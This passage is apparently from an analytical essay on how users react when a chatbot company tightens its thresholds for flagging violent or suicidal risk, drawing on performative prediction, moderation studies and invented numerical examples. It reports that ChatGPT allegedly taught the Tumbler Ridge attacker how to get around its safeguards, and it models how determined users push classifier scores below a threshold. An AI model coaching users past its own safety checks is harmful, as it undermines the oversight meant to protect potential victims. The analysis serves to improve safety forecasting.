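People may write different things under a new rule, so a company that knew q exactly could still make a bad forecast. Re-scoring and replay estimate only the mechanical effect of a change, while controlled rollouts and post-market surveillance can also detect the behavioural response. The larger that response is, the less a company can rely on re-scoring and replay, although they are quicker.

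### The Lucas critique and performative prediction

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people's decisions depend on the policy in force. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Inflation raised employment only when it took people by surprise. If a government accepted permanently higher inflation to create jobs, the extra jobs would disappear once people came to expect it, even though the past pattern suggested they would last.

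The link between what people write and how dangerous they are may also weaken once users learn that the company calls the police, even if it was strong when nobody expected messages to have consequences.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the connection to Lucas explicit. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it expects a default makes a default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that people produce under rule θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the loss when that rule handles case Z. The loss might be 1 for a missed case and 0 otherwise. The average loss of rule θ′ on data from rule θ is

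DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Re-scoring old traffic gives DPR(old, new), but what the company will experience after the launch is DPR(new, new). The total effect of the change is the sum of two parts:

mechanical effect = DPR(old, new) − DPR(old, old)

behavioural response = DPR(new, new) − DPR(old, new)

A company might try to deal with the second part by readjusting its rule to the latest traffic every month. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles on a stable rule if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and people's behaviour is not too sensitive to the rule. That stable rule may still not be the best one available. The proof also doesn't cover a count of missed cases at a cut-off, which is neither smooth nor convex.

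The theory also provides no estimate of how much people react. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) write in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that they know of no study that has built a dataset by launching a series of models and recording how people's data changed. Researchers usually invent the reaction or add a simulated one to real data.

### A stricter rule that loses half its gain

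Suppose a million users a week have acute-risk conversations and the system catches 80% of them. A stricter rule would catch 88%, or 10% more cases. As users learned about the rule, 4.5% of those at risk would stop confiding in the chatbot or move to another service.

| Invented example, per week | Old rule | New rule, same behaviour | New rule, after users adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in acute-risk conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 954,500 |
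| Sensitivity | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Cases caught | 800,000 | 880,000 | 840,000 |
| People at risk whom the system doesn't reach | 200,000 | 120,000 | 160,000 |

The mechanical effect is 80,000 more cases caught, but the behavioural response reduces that by 40,000, leaving a total gain of 40,000. The company's checks would not show the loss, because sensitivity is still 88% among the people who keep talking. The company might see a fall in acute-risk conversations as good news.

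If a new rule catches a fraction g more cases than the old one, the gain disappears when a fraction g/(1 + g) of the people at risk stop talking to the system. Here, that fraction is 9.1%. Changes in behaviour can also favour a looser rule. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 in the original example misses 100,000 more people, but the system would catch as many as before if 12.5% more people at risk confided in it.

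### Deterrence and displacement

A stricter rule can lead people to give up the behaviour (deterrence), hide it from the system (evasion) or take it to another service (displacement). People in distress may also stop mentioning their distress for fear of being reported (silence). All four reduce the number of flags, but only deterrence makes people less dangerous.

*The Great Ban* (2024) reports that after Reddit banned more than 2,000 communities in 2020, 15.6% of their core users left the site. The 13,963 who stayed became 6.57% less toxic on average, but a minority became much more toxic. A later analysis, *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024), estimates the average fall at 4.1% and finds that about 5% of users became significantly more toxic. Among the 13,963 users in the earlier study, 5% would be about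 700 people.

Neither result shows what the people who left did next. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) tracked, for up to two years, members of two other banned Reddit communities who had moved to Voat, a similar site. About 20% of a typical member's messages had been toxic on Reddit, compared with almost 40% on Voat. The study included only people who had moved, so it can't show how many others stopped posting.

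Together, the two sets of findings show how a ban could look successful on one site and still do harm overall. Suppose that the people who left after the 2020 ban had been as toxic as those who stayed, and that everyone kept posting at the same rate. If more than about two-thirds of those who left had moved elsewhere and become twice as toxic, total toxicity would have risen. The true share is unknown, and it could not be calculated from Reddit's own data.

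Displacement may matter more for chatbots than for online communities. A community that moves to a small site usually loses much of its audience, which limits the damage. But a person who wants help with an attack doesn't need an audience, and can ask another company's chatbot or a model running on a home computer.

### Evasion and the second account in Tumbler Ridge

When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, a forecast that ignored changes in behavior would have counted the case as caught. But O'Leary disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for finding people who return after a ban had missed. The company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then told the police. O'Leary promised to improve the system and periodically review OpenAI's thresholds for detecting possible violence.

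*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes an American journalist's findings that ChatGPT had also taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. If so, the evasion was partly due to faulty replies from the chatbot, which a company can test for before a release.

The public evidence doesn't show whether the ban made the attacker more careful. OpenAI is contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

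One case also can't show how often banned users come back. A company could estimate this the way ecologists count animals. Suppose one detection method finds 300 returning users, a second finds 200, and 60 people are on both lists. The second method found 60 of the 300 people on the first list, or 20%. If the methods are independent, its 200 are probably about 20% of all returning users, so the total is about 1,000. The estimate will be too low if the most careful people escape both methods, and they may be the most dangerous.

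### Silence

Many people in danger already tell no one. *Characterizing Silence* cites a study in which 22% of adolescents with suicidal thoughts had told nobody about them. It also cites *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 513 young Australians who had experienced suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. Of these, 39% had never told the professional about them.

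Fear of the consequences is one reason people withhold information. In *Understanding adolescents’ perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, young people said they held back on screening forms because they didn't know what doctors had to tell their parents. A chatbot that alerts parents could have the same effect, though an alert to someone the user has chosen may be less frightening.

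*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) reports a randomised trial with 562 students at three Californian high schools. Each student listened to a recording of a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who heard neither.

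That is a relative difference of 16%. If the same share of at-risk users in the invented example went silent, the stricter rule would catch about 740,000 people, fewer than the old rule did. But the students were only stating their intentions, and people notice a doctor's promise much more than a threshold.

Surveys of chatbot users suggest that similar fears apply to AI. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 21% turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that a hospital stay would leave a husband with Alzheimer's without care.

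The participants also ranked six possible replies to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts. Three mainly continued the conversation, and three offered crisis resources or a human. The researchers subtracted the second group's average rank from the first group's, so +3 means the strongest possible preference for outside help.

| Participants | Preference for outside help |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
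| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more signs of high risk | +0.07 |

The people in most danger had almost no preference for the response that a stricter rule would make more common. The question was hypothetical, so this doesn't show that they would stop talking to a chatbot. But AI was the only support for 16% of the participants, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. If they stopped confiding in a chatbot, they might not tell anyone.

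*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) similarly found that people who had turned to AI in a crisis were willing to accept help but overwhelmingly wary of services run by humans. Reassurance may only partly reduce this wariness. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 American chatbot users to rate privacy controls in imagined situations. The ability to delete conversations and data most increased their willingness to seek emotional support from a chatbot, but they often doubted that such controls would work as promised.

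Some US states require therapists to warn potential victims of a patient's threats. *Doing Their Duty* (Griffin Edwards, 2014) compared changes in homicide rates across states that introduced these laws at different times, and found that a mandatory duty to warn raised the rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. The suggested explanation is that some patients avoided treatment that would have prevented violence.

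An effect of that size would mean the laws caused about one homicide in 21, which seems like a lot for a change that works only through therapy. Edwards ran several checks, but other changes in the same states could have contributed. The study is better evidence that a duty to report can backfire than of how much harm it does.

### Ordinary users and determined ones

People sometimes adapt only a little, or in ways that help. In OpenAI's replay study, changes in traffic alone produced errors of at most a factor of about 2.5, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that people, even repeat offenders, broke fewer rules after Facebook deleted their comments. But almost none of the people in these studies were planning an attack, and someone planning one has much more to gain from evading detection.

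A standard model of evasion, which Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, shows why this matters. A user changes a message if the benefit of escaping detection, B, is greater than the cost of the change. Researchers often assume that the cost rises with the square of the change, so that lowering a score by d costs k × d². The largest change worth making is then

d = √(B / k)

A person who values escape 100 times as much will therefore change their score by up to ten times as much. If ordinary users would lower their scores by at most 0.02, a threshold of 0.80 still catches those who would have scored 0.82 or more. A determined user could lower a score of 0.95 to 0.75, below the threshold, and remain just as dangerous. In the model, people know how the system scores them. This is rarely true at first, but a persistent user can learn from the system's decisions.

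Would-be attackers are so rare that average behaviour would hardly change even if all of them learned to evade the classifier. A company can learn more about determined users from skilled testers and from what banned users do later than from a trial on ordinary users.

### How long to wait

Early results from a rollout can mislead because people take time to learn about a rule. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of a change in navigation advice, whereas loan applicants may take years to work out what a bank's new model rewards. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, describe this gradual adaptation as

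Qₜ = Tr(θ, Qₜ₋₁)

where Qₜ is the population's behaviour in period t, and the function Tr gives the way it changes under rule θ. Different groups may adapt at different speeds.

In the invented example, suppose that some users will eventually go silent or leave, and that each week 5% of those in this group who haven't yet done so will do so.

| Invented example, time since launch | Extra cases caught per week |
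|---|---|
| At launch | 80,000 |
| 2 weeks | 76,100 |
| 13 weeks | 60,500 |
| 26 weeks | 50,500 |
| 52 weeks | 42,800 |
| Eventually | 40,000 |

A two-week trial would show nearly twice the lasting gain, but six months of data would give a much better forecast. The gain falls by 19,500 in the first quarter and by about 10,000 in the second. If each fall is about half the one before, the remaining falls add up to roughly the latest one, so the company can expect the gain to shrink by about another 10,000. This forecast holds only if people keep adapting at a steady rate, which a widely reported police case could easily disturb.

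Short studies can also exaggerate a response. In the week after Facebook deleted a first-time offender's comment, the user posted 4.6 fewer comments. Over four weeks, the reduction was 2.0 comments and no longer statistically significant.

Even the 1% rollout described earlier would include enough users to detect a 4.5% fall in acute-risk conversations within a week. But people hear about rules from friends and the news, and they will hear little about a rule that applies to so few users. Their behavior may therefore change little however long the trial runs, then change more once the rule covers everyone.

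People in a control group may also stop mentioning that they are at risk, because someone who reads that the company reports users to the police can't know that the old rule still applies to them. Comparing the groups would then miss much of the rule's effect on what people disclose. To measure that effect, the company could introduce and announce the rule in some countries months before others, and compare how often people in each country talk about being at risk. It should also check whether they still use the service. People who still use it but no longer mention distress may be hiding it or may be better, and only health records or surveys could show which.

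Lucas thought economists could hope to predict people's reactions to a new policy only when people understood it. Companies that change thresholds quietly therefore make the response harder to forecast, although publishing the exact thresholds would help people evade them. A company could instead explain whom it contacts and in what circumstances. In the 1997 trial, 62% of the students who heard a promise of confidentiality with exceptions said they would return to the doctor, compared with 53% of those who heard nothing about confidentiality. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that openness about the exceptions made students less willing to return.
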